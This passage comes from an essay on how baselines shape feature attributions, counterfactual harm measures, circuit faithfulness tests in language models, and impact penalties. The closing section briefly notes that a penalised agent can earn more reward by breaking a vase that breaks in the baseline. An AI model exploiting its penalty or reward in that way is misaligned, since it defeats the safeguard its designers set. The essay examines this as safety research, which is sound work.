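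*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) uses all the neutral inputs as baselines instead of picking one. It averages integrated gradients over real cases whose predictions are close to neutral, giving the closest ones the most weight. This avoids inventing an applicant who might not resemble anyone in the data. It also avoids relying on the average input, which may not produce the average prediction when the model is nonlinear.

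Hentschel defines the neutral prediction as the best constant guess by someone who knows nothing about the case. The best guess again depends on the loss function. If four customers cost an insurer 0, 0, 0 and 10, Hentschel would use the average, 2.5. An accurate model would predict 0 or 10 for each customer, so no prediction would be close to 2.5. To reach 2.5, the method would have to mix all four customers in their original proportions, which is what expected gradients does.

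Hentschel applies the same idea to Shapley values in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026), and points out that marginal Shapley values can involve unrealistic combinations of features even when the baseline is neutral.

The two proposals also disagree about which prediction is neutral. Suppose a lender's applicants have an average default risk of 10%, the lender rejects anyone above 20%, and the model gives one applicant a risk of 15%. The attributions add up to +5 points when measured from the average, explaining why the applicant is riskier than average, and to −5 points when measured from the cut-off, explaining why the lender approved the applicant. Hentschel prefers the average but accepts that the method works with either, and argues that the choice should depend on the question the explanation is meant to answer.

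## Fifth view: the question asked decides the baseline

"Because Adam was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple rather than nothing. It doesn't explain why he ate an apple rather than a pear, or why Adam ate it and Satan didn't. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* uses this example to show that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can be several different questions, each with its own set of alternatives. On the fifth view, questions about effects always work this way. They ask why one thing happened rather than another, and the other thing is the baseline, so no baseline is right or wrong until someone says which question they are asking.

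The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) built a theory of explanation on this idea in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*. According to AcaWiki's *The pragmatic theory of explanation*, a why-question has three parts: the fact to explain, the alternatives to it, and a rule for what kind of information is relevant. Van Fraassen tells a story in which a guest complains about a tower's long shadow. The host replies that the tower went up in 1930 and is 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 that year. An astronomer might have mentioned the angle of the sun instead. Both answers explain why the shadow is long rather than short, but for people who want to know different things.

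Some philosophers think causation works the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes a proposal by Jonathan Schaffer (2005) that a causal claim has four terms: c rather than c* causes e rather than e*. Feature attribution has the same four terms, because it explains how the input x rather than the baseline x′ produces the output f(x) rather than f(x′). Attributions reported without the baseline therefore leave out x′ and f(x′).

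Several researchers have applied this idea to Shapley values. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets them as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the model's average output. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person receiving the explanation should deliberately choose the baseline. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) compares the marginal and conditional versions with one based on causal knowledge, and concludes that none is best in general because each answers a different question.

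The alternative output doesn't always determine the answer by itself. In the earlier example of a model that ignores a duplicate feature, the marginal and conditional versions both explained why the output was 1 rather than 0, but they divided the credit differently. To choose between them, we also need to know, as with the tower, whether the relevant information is what the model reads or what each feature reveals.

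On this view, many of the earlier disagreements were between people asking different questions. For example, zero, resample and optimal ablation each answer a different question about a component, which counts against Li and Janson's suggestion that optimal ablation is canonical.

### Counterfactual harm

The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is comparative. Under this definition, the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if they would have been better off overall without it. Harm is a good test of the fifth view because people often talk about it as if it needed no comparison.

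Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. "Without it" can mean many things, so their formula requires a default action, written ā, to compare with the actual action a:

harm of a relative to ā = E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a))]

U(a) measures how well a person does after action a, and U(ā) how well the same person would have done after the default. E is the average over people. Taking the maximum with zero stops one person's gain from cancelling another's loss. If only survival matters, the harm is the probability that a patient dies after a but would have lived after ā.

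Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% of patients recover, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently prefer Treatment 1. Their definition of harm gives a reason for this preference. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without it.

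To see what happens with other defaults, we need to know how the outcomes are related. Richens and colleagues assume that patients have three independent traits:

- 50% are robust, so they recover even without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to Treatment 1.
- 20% are allergic to Treatment 2.

A patient dies after Treatment 1 only if they are resistant and not robust, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A patient dies after Treatment 2 only if they are allergic, which also has a probability of 0.2. So the probability of dying after Treatment 1 but surviving Treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the probability of the reverse is the same.

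| Action taken | Harm relative to no treatment | Harm relative to Treatment 1 | Harm relative to Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

Richens and colleagues give the harm of each treatment relative to no treatment. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) also gives 0.16 for Treatment 1. The other nonzero figures are new calculations from the same three traits.

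Treatment 1 harms nobody if patients would otherwise have gone untreated, but it harms 16% of them if they would otherwise have received Treatment 2. The two figures of 0.16 have to match because the treatments have the same recovery rate, but their size depends on the assumption of independence. Both would be 0 if the same patients died after both treatments, and 0.20 if no patient died after both. Better evidence could show how much the deaths under the two treatments overlap, while choosing a column means choosing a baseline.

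The default can also change which treatment an AI system recommends. Richens and colleagues propose that a system should maximise

expected utility − λ × expected harm

where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. Both treatments have an expected utility of 0.8, so the system picks the less harmful one. That is Treatment 1 if the default is no treatment or Treatment 1, but Treatment 2 if the default is Treatment 2. In a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, Richens and colleagues used a dose of zero as the default. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the recommended dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day.

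The best argument for letting the question set the default comes from cases where a patient dies untreated. If a passer-by with no medical duty gives no treatment, Richens and colleagues use no treatment as the default, so the harm is 0. If a doctor gives no treatment, against guidelines that require Treatment 1, the default is Treatment 1 and the expected harm in the table is 0.30. The passer-by and the doctor did the same thing, but most people would judge them differently.

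### Comparing with a default outcome

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility instead of a default action. The default utility is a level of wellbeing, such as that of being cured or receiving a normal tip. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when another available action could have led to a better one. For example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in a European country where they don't.

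With "cured" as the default, Beckers and colleagues find that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. The 4-point gap comes from how their definition of a cause applies to the 4% of patients (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) who would die whatever the doctor did. Under Treatment 1, these patients die of the disease, so Beckers and colleagues don't count the treatment as the cause. Treatment 2 kills them before the disease can, so it counts as the cause, just as a murderer is still responsible if the victim was about to die anyway.

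They object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm. Doing nothing would then seem preferable to Treatment 2, even though Treatment 2 saves many more people. This is a good objection to minimising harm alone, but Richens and colleagues also count expected utility. When Treatment 2 is the only treatment available, it scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so their system would leave patients untreated only if λ were above 3.

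Another objection concerns a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero, although the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that no action is harmful relative to itself, and that someone asking about the harm of the drug should compare it with no treatment. This reply is reasonable, but it means the default can't always be what the doctor was supposed to do.

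Richens and colleagues also find problems with a default utility. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals $50 using Bob's credit card, and Eve feels sorry for Bob and gives him $50. If the default is $1, Bob ends up at the default, so the theft counts as harmless. To count the full loss, the default would have to be at least $51, which is more than Bob ever had. They also think the 16% figure for Treatment 1 is misleading in ordinary medicine, where doctors would normally say that Treatment 1 is less effective than Treatment 2 for those patients, not that it harms them.

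Both definitions therefore need someone to supply a default. Richens and colleagues leave this to the person using the formula. Beckers and colleagues also give no general recipe, and they regard the resulting disagreements as a strength. For example, when people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending their life, their definition can represent this as a disagreement about the default.

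### What the axioms leave open

Researchers often justify attribution methods with axioms, which are properties that any good method should have. Completeness is one of these axioms, but it holds for every baseline, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness can also make attributions unreliable for some common questions. Suppose two models score loan applicants by income alone. Model A's score equals the applicant's income. Model B's score rises from 0 at an income of 0 to 4 at an income of 1, then falls by 2 for each further unit. An applicant with an income of 2 scores 2 in both models. With an income of 0 as the baseline, any complete method gives income a credit of 2 in both. But earning slightly more would raise the applicant's score in Model A and lower it in Model B.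 The attributions correctly explain why the score is 2 rather than 0, but the applicant can't use them to tell whether a pay rise would help.

Their main theorem generalises this example to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the credit it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. The theorem doesn't cover conditional Shapley values, which are not linear in this sense because they can give credit to a feature the model ignores.

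We start with an input, one of its features and a range of values around that feature's actual value. We then choose any two ways the output could behave within the range, such as rising and falling. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The baseline, or some of the baseline distribution, lies outside the range.
2. The possible models include ones that behave in each of the two ways within the range and are made of straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy this.

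Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attributions to tell the two behaviours apart must satisfy

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case success rates on models with each kind of behaviour. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the test isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by showing that a model can behave in any chosen way near the input and still receive any chosen attribution, because its behaviour further away can offset the effect of its behaviour near the input.

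The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every model in a large class. It doesn't show that attributions fail for every model, or that they divide f(x) − f(x′) incorrectly. The methods work for linear models. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, because they don't depend on what the model does far from x.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks, since training might produce models that are easier to explain than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, then used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but none did well on images.

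The first assumption gives some support to the fifth view. The applicant wants to know about a small pay rise, so an income of 0 is a poor baseline. If we use 1.9, income gets a credit of +0.1 in Model A and −0.2 in Model B, which correctly separates them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend going further by defining the task precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. Assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change, they calculate that in one example with 10 features, about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%.

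A clear question doesn't always lead to a good baseline, though. In those experiments, integrated gradients generally did worse on the same tasks with a baseline of zeros than with each feature's minimum value. Bilodeau and colleagues say that knowing the right baseline in advance requires detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

### Inaction or expectation

An online discussion between the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna shows that people can disagree about a baseline because they have different questions in mind. Shah suggested that people find news impactful when it changes how good they expect their future to be. The natural baseline would then be the state before the news arrived.

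Krakovna replied that this measures the total impact from every source. Suppose one passenger on a crowded bus steps on your foot and another steals your wallet. Compared with your state before the journey, the impact includes both the injury and the theft. To measure only the first passenger's impact, Krakovna would use the stepwise inaction baseline, in which that passenger does nothing from that moment on. Your wallet is still stolen in this baseline, so only the injury to your foot counts.

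Shah preferred to compare the passenger's behaviour with what you expected them to do. This gives the same answer on the bus, because we don't usually expect a particular person to step on our foot, but a different answer for driving. Under stepwise inaction, the baseline is a world where the other drivers suddenly stop controlling their cars, so everyone who drives normally has a huge impact on you. Krakovna suggested a baseline in which the other drivers never left their garages. Shah objected that the roads in that baseline would always be empty, so you would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 mph.

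| What the other drivers do in the baseline | Traffic in the baseline | Impact of normal driving |
|---|---|---|
| Lose consciousness at the wheel | Crashes and jams | Large, because it prevents them |
| Never leave their garages | Empty roads | Large, because it slows you down |
| Drive as you expected | Ordinary traffic | About zero |

Shah also asked when the inaction is supposed to begin. Unlike a simulated task, a person's life has no obvious starting point from which to imagine them doing nothing.

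Krakovna accepted that inaction baselines have problems, but pointed out that baselines based on expectations have problems too. Someone has to work out what would have happened if events had gone as expected, and people may not know what they expected. For example, you may be surprised by a friend's behaviour but also think you should have seen it coming.

By the end, Shah and Krakovna disagreed less than it first seemed. Shah said that perhaps no natural baseline exists, and that the proposal was meant to predict what people would call impactful. Shah had no strong opinion about which baseline would best prevent a catastrophe. Krakovna had a different purpose, which was mainly to penalise an agent for the effects it causes. Their discussion supports the fifth view, but the driving example is still a problem for using inaction as the baseline when measuring what one agent does to others.

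### Objections to the fifth view

Some philosophers think that causation needs no comparison, so "Did this cause that?" has an answer whatever alternative the speaker has in mind. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, argues that "Why P?" and "Why P rather than Q?" can and should be understood as equivalent. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) criticises the idea that context determines both the contrast and what counts as relevant. These objections matter less for measurement, because even if "Did tofacitinib help this patient?" has an answer without a comparison, the size of the effect depends on whether we subtract the result for placebo or for etanercept.

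A more practical worry is that people will choose the question that suits them. The maker of Treatment 1 could advertise that its treatment harms nobody, compared with no treatment. The maker of Treatment 2 could advertise that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, compared with Treatment 2. Both claims would be true, and each company could say it had answered a different question.

Richens and colleagues' definition of harm can leave even more room for this, because it lets people count only some of the routes by which an action affects someone. They use this option to distinguish two cases. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents another thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare them from being tortured to death. Each act prevents something worse, so the two cases have the same causal structure. Richens and colleagues ignore the prevented event in the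 first case, so the thief harmed Bob, but they count it in the second, so the shooter did not harm the captive. These verdicts match most people's intuitions, but Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the routes gives a researcher too much freedom to "tailor the results".

Defenders can reply that the other views allow the same freedom but make it harder to see. Someone who thinks a baseline should represent absence can still choose between black, white and blurred images. If a company has to say "relative to no treatment", a reader can at least ask about the other columns of the table. The proposal in *The Explanation Game* also helps, because a rejected loan applicant who chooses the comparison has no reason to choose one that suits the lender. This reply works when the person affected knows enough to ask. But patients who see only the advertisement can't work out the other columns,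 so they also need rules about what companies must report.

The other difficulty is that some questions don't determine a single baseline. "Does Treatment 1 harm patients, compared with the alternatives?" is a clear question in ordinary English, but the table gives two answers, 0 and 0.16. *Causation and contrast classes* argues that a causal claim about a set of alternatives is well defined only if it holds relative to all of them or none of them. By a similar standard, Treatment 2 is harmful, because it does harm relative to both alternatives. For Treatment 1, we have to ask about each alternative separately.

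People may also disagree about which alternatives were available. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a stationary car 8 seconds ahead. Its rules allow 10 seconds for Bob, the driver, to take control, so rather than hand over to him, it steers into a safety fence and injures him. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured Bob more severely. Bob compares it with an immediate warning, which he claims would have let him avoid both the fence and the other car. Both are asking whether the car harmed Bob, but they use different baselines. Beckers and colleagues can express the dispute precisely by adding "warn the driver" to the list of possible actions. Their definition doesn't determine whether that action belongs on the list. That depends partly on what the car could have done and partly on what we think a manufacturer owes its customers.

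## Do findings about a model's workings survive a change of baseline?

People who disagree about which baseline to use could still agree on most findings if the findings didn't depend on that choice. Several researchers have checked this by repeating an analysis of a model under two or more baselines. Some findings hardly changed, while others changed in size or direction, or disappeared.

### How researchers score a circuit

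To test a proposed circuit, researchers keep it running, replace everything else in the network with baseline values, and see how much of the model's behaviour remains. They call the result the circuit's faithfulness. When the task is to choose between two names, a common formula is

faithfulness = (right name's score − wrong name's score, with only the circuit running) ÷ (the same difference in the full model) × 100%

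If the full model scores "Ann" 4 points above "Ben" and the circuit alone scores "Ann" 3 points above, the circuit's faithfulness is 75%. Negative faithfulness means the circuit scores the wrong name, "Ben", higher. Faithfulness above 100% means the circuit favours the right name by a wider margin than the full model does, which is also a failure because the circuit is supposed to reproduce the model's behaviour.

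### Three circuits retested

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that go into a test of circuit faithfulness, and the replacement value is only one of them. Researchers also choose how finely to divide the model, and whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along one connection. They choose which word positions to change, whether to break a clean run or restore a corrupted one, and whether to replace the circuit or everything outside it. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed each used a different combination.

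They then retested three published circuits. The best known is the GPT-2 circuit that chooses between two names, which its discoverers had scored at 87%. The discoverers had described the circuit as a set of connections between attention heads, but they tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages. This left some connections outside the circuit intact. When Miller and colleagues replaced every connection outside the circuit, the typical score rose well above 100%. Using values from other prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, as did replacing values at every word position. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero.

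The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 1 point on one prompt and 4 points on another, while the circuit prefers it by 3 points and 2 points. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5 = 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Averaging the two percentages, 300% and 50%, gives 175%. The circuit's discoverers had divided averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging percentages. On real prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent.

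The second circuit completes descriptions of Python functions in a small four-layer model. The circuit did much better when Miller and colleagues replaced connections with averages than when they used values from other prompts. They point out that a different test might have changed how much the circuit's discoverers trusted it.

The third circuit helps Pythia-2.8B recall whether a famous athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When Miller and colleagues replaced all the model's activations with averages, the model was right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing among three sports. When they used values from a prompt about another athlete instead, accuracy fell to 0%, whether they replaced every activation or only those outside the circuit. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the replacement values were evidence for a wrong answer, which Li and Janson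 would call spoofing.

Miller and colleagues don't treat the score of zero as a refutation, because the circuit's discoverers wanted to find where the model recalls the sport and hadn't claimed to have found everything the task needs. When Miller and colleagues replaced the circuit and left the rest of the model alone, performance collapsed with both kinds of replacement. So the evidence that the model needs this circuit held up under both baselines, but the evidence about how well the circuit works by itself depended on which one was used.

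### The baseline as part of the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". Their clearest evidence comes from the tiny compiled transformers described earlier, where the right circuit should be known. Earlier researchers had used these models to test three automatic circuit-search programs, none of which fully recovered the known circuit. But the researchers had defined that circuit as the connections a model needs when the others are set to zero, while the programs substituted values from other inputs, or approximated doing so.

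Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit using values from other inputs, and made all three programs score individual connections. All three then found the circuit perfectly. The programs had seemed unreliable partly because the researchers had compared their results with a circuit defined using a different baseline.

This explains why zeros and averages can both be legitimate, but it doesn't explain all the variation in faithfulness scores. For the name circuit, faithfulness rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more prompts to calculate the averages. An average over a few prompts is an estimate of the average over all such prompts, and a larger sample improves it. Some of the disagreement between scores is therefore ordinary measurement error, which more data can reduce, though more data won't settle whether to use zeros or averages.

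### When a cause disappears

A change of baseline can also remove an apparent cause. One researcher split the activations in a layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B into features and chose one that responds when a word appears for the second time. To find which attention head drives this feature, the researcher ablated the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 artificial prompts that each contained a repetition.

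| Head ablated | Change in the feature with zeros | Change with averages |
|---|---|---|
| Head 3 | −57% | +7% |
| Head 0 | −19% | +4% |
| Head 6 | −12% | +1% |
| Head 2 | about 0 | +14% |

When ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, head 3 looks like the main cause of the feature's activation. When it uses averages instead, ablating any of these heads slightly increases the activation, so none of them looks like the cause.

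The feature may depend on something head 3 outputs on all of these prompts, which averages would preserve, or it may be reacting to an off-distribution value. The averages aren't clearly the better test, because they came from the same prompts, all of which contained a repeated word. They may have preserved a signal of that repetition, just as averages over Python prompts preserved the Python feature. Averages over ordinary text would be a useful third test.

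The choice of baseline mattered for only some features in this layer. Ablating head 6 reduced another feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30% with either baseline.

### When the circuit itself changes

Miller and colleagues mostly tested circuits that others had found. But the baseline can also affect which circuit a search finds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied a search method called EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients to score a model's connections and keeps the highest-scoring ones. They ran it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with three baselines: values from a second prompt, averages over prompts, and separate averages for each word position.

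Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in at least one. The table shows the comparisons in which only the baseline differs. The numbers of shared connections follow from the overlaps and circuit sizes they report.

| Task | Baselines compared | Connections in each circuit | Shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
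| Matching a verb to its subject | Second prompt, average | 25 and 24 | 24 | 0.960 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | Second prompt, average by position | 25 and 22 | 21 | 0.808 |
| Choosing a later year | Average, second prompt | 28 and 16 | 16 | 0.571 |
| Choosing a later year | Average, average by position | 28 and 33 | 14 | 0.298 |
| Choosing a name | Average by position, second prompt | 6 and 7 | 2 | 0.182 |
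| Choosing a name | Average by position, average | 6 and 7 | 2 | 0.182 |

On the verb task, all three baselines lead to nearly the same circuit. On the year task, switching from the average to a second prompt drops 12 connections and adds none, so the second prompt gives a smaller version of the same explanation. On the name task, the circuits from different baselines have little in common.

Circuits can also change when the baseline stays the same. When Méloux and colleagues kept the baseline fixed and randomly redrew the prompts from the same dataset, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561 across three models and three tasks. An overlap of 0.571 after a change of baseline is therefore unremarkable. An overlap of 0.182 is harder to dismiss, but these circuits have so few connections that changing a handful of them greatly affects the overlap.

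Agreement between baselines also doesn't show that a circuit is right. The verb circuits were nearly identical across baselines, yet their answers differed from the full model's on 73% to 75% of prompts. The circuits for choosing a year overlapped less, but their answers differed from the model's on only 19% to 41% of prompts.

### Zeros and the dispute over weight-sparse circuits

A search for the smallest circuit that can do a task can also exploit the baseline. This may have happened in a replication of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). Gao and colleagues trained language models with most of their weights held at zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the models to isolate the part responsible for each of several tasks, and many of the remaining neurons corresponded to natural concepts.

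*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes the replication, which used two-layer models trained on simple stories. Gao and colleagues had replaced pruned activations with their averages over the training text. In the replication, zeros usually gave much smaller circuits for the same performance, so the rest of the project used zeros. Four checks then suggested that these circuits didn't work the way the full models did:

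- **A nonsense task:** pruning found a circuit that ended sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when". It was over 95% accurate with only about 30 components. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10.
- **Missing attention:** in one full model, a head attended strongly to the person's name, but in the circuit it attended equally to every word.
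- **Changed roles:** some components responded to different things in the circuit and in the full model. One detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model.
- **A different rule:** prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" call for a pronoun that matches the first name. The two people had opposite genders in all the prompts used for pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right on 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always got them wrong.

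These are good reasons to distrust the replication's circuits, but they are weaker evidence against Gao and colleagues' circuits, because those used averages. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* concedes that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 components for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The baseline's effect on size is also in dispute, because one commenter had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits than zeros. Someone would have to run the same four checks on circuits pruned with averages to settle the matter.

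Zeros can make a small circuit look good partly because the network rescales its activations just before producing an answer. Pruning with zeros shrinks the activations, so the rescaling magnifies whatever is left, and a few components can have as much influence as many did before. Circuits became much larger when the replication held the rescaling at its original level. This didn't reliably fix the problem, since on prompts with two people of the same gender it improved one model's circuits but made another's worse.

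Another commenter suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded components to switch off. A circuit that works only because the discarded components cancel each other out would do badly on this test. The adversary would need limits, since it could also break a good circuit by exploiting random noise.

### How much a baseline can change an attribution score

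For attribution, we can compare the effect of changing the baseline with the effect of changing the method. In the test on 500 ImageNet photographs described earlier, the DiffID score of integrated gradients nearly doubled, from 0.156 with a baseline of zeros to 0.304 with a blurred image. The main experiment in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compares ten attribution methods on ResNet-18. Integrated gradients with a black image scores 0.159 and comes eighth. The paper's own method also starts from black, but follows a path that adds the broad structure of the image before the fine detail. It scores 0.342 and comes first.

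A score of 0.304 would put ordinary integrated gradients third. This comparison is rough because the two experiments may differ in other ways and some other methods might also improve with a blurred baseline. But the second-place method already starts from a blurred image. A reader who saw only the main results could attribute the method's weakness to its straight path, when it comes partly from the black baseline.

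### Findings that held

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* is the most thorough check on whether a broad conclusion survives. The study covers five language models with 2 to 4 billion weights and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. It asks whether each task has its own circuit, and measures this with

specificity gap = accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is removed − average accuracy lost when another task's circuit is removed

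A gap near zero means removing the circuit for addition hurts addition no more than removing the circuit for science questions does. The study also measures necessity, the extra accuracy lost by removing a circuit rather than a random set of parts of the same size and type. This loss is given as a share of normal accuracy.

The study built circuits both from large components (attention heads and the blocks of neurons between them) and from individual neurons. It found them using EAP-IG and a second search method called RelP. The table gives averages over all models and tasks.

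| Circuits | Necessity: zeros | Necessity: averages | Specificity gap: zeros | Specificity gap: averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Neuron circuits are much more specific to their tasks than component circuits under either baseline. Accuracy losses under the two baselines correlated at 0.97 for components, and at 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons. Individual figures still changed with the baseline, such as the gap for EAP-IG neuron circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, which rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points. The conclusion held because the difference between neurons and components was much larger than these changes.

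This check changed the baseline only when removing circuits, not when searching for them. The search method made a large difference. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. A researcher who tried several baselines with one search method could easily underestimate how uncertain the circuit is.

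### A stable result can still be misread

A result can hold under several baselines and still not mean what it seems to. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which read an image as a sequence. They replaced each block's output with its average and measured how much accuracy fell on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. When they used outputs from other images instead, the 12 blocks of the smallest model, MambaVision-T, ranked by accuracy loss in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

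Replacing a block's output also disturbs the network, and some places in a network may be sensitive to any disturbance, so the blocks whose replacement does the most damage may not be the ones that compute the most important information. Kousar and Zia tested this possibility with a size-matched null, a disturbance of the same size in the same place but unrelated to what the block computed. If replacing an output with its average changes three numbers by 3, −1 and 0, the null might change them by 0, 3 and −1.

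In MambaVision-T, replacing one block's output with its average lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average. The nulls lowered it by almost the same amount, with an average difference of 0.016 points and a margin of uncertainty that includes zero. For most blocks, the damage therefore depended mainly on where the disturbance landed. Comparing averages with outputs from other images couldn't have revealed this, because both replacements disturb the network in the same places.

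Null damage doesn't always match real damage. To compare models, Kousar and Zia divided the typical difference between the two by the typical damage, after correcting for noise. This ratio was 0.20 in MambaVision-T and 0.91 in DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, so what the block had computed mattered much more in DeiT-Small. The ratio was 0.24 in Swin-T, a transformer with a layout closer to MambaVision's.

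A null can also mislead. Shuffling can put large values where the network normally has small ones, which may be off-distribution. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled null caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second null on MambaVision-T that keeps every number in place but flips some of the signs, and it led to the same conclusion. They also averaged over ten shuffles, because one can be unrepresentative. In the first block of Swin-T, the real ablation appeared 1.65 points worse than the null with a single shuffle, but averaging over ten reduced the difference to 0.32.

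Removing many blocks together gave a different result. Replacing all six attention blocks in MambaVision-T lowered the score by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. Matching nulls in the same six places lowered it by 7.8 points, even when Kousar and Zia shuffled the blocks in the same way so that their disturbances could still add up. What the blocks compute therefore clearly matters when they are all removed together. Removing a single block probably has little effect because the others can compensate.

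### What separates the two groups

The table sorts the main findings by whether they held under the baselines that researchers tried, which in most cases means only two.

| Finding | Baselines compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron circuits are more specific to a task than component circuits | Zeros, averages | Held |
| Pythia needs the sports circuit | Averages, another prompt | Held |
| Which MambaVision-T blocks do the most damage | Averages, another image | Held |
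| Which connections Llama uses to match verbs | Another prompt, two kinds of average | Mostly held |
| How well the sports circuit works by itself | Averages, another prompt | Changed |
| Which connections Llama uses to choose a name | Another prompt, two kinds of average | Changed |
| How small a weight-sparse circuit can be | Zeros, averages | Changed |
| How well integrated gradients scores | Zeros, average colour, blur | Changed |
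| Head 3 drives Gemma's repetition feature | Zeros, averages | Disappeared |

Many of the findings that held compare two measurements made with the same baseline. If replacing activations with zeros makes every ablation look more damaging, it can inflate the losses from ablating two circuits without changing which loss is larger. The baseline similarly cancelled out of the comparison between the two doses in the drug trial. In a network it cancels only approximately, so a large difference is more likely than a small one to survive a change of baseline.

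How much of the network a test replaces also seems to matter. Removing a small circuit leaves most of the model working normally, while testing a circuit by itself puts baseline values almost everywhere else. The sports circuit gave consistent results when it was removed but not when it was tested by itself. In Oskin's experiments, too, the baseline mattered much more when only the circuit remained than when only the circuit was missing.

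Head 3 in Gemma is an exception, since that test replaced a single head and left everything else running. The test measured the activation of one feature, which can respond directly to a constant in the head's output. Accuracy may not reflect such small shifts, because it changes only when the model's top answer changes. That could make accuracy a steadier measure, but it also means a finding can look stable because accuracy is too coarse to show the baseline's effect.

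## What an agent does when it is penalised for departing from a baseline

An impact penalty lowers an agent's reward as deviation from the baseline grows, so training pushes the agent to keep that deviation small. If a vase breaks in the baseline, the agent can earn more reward by breaking the vase.

### The penalty and its two parts

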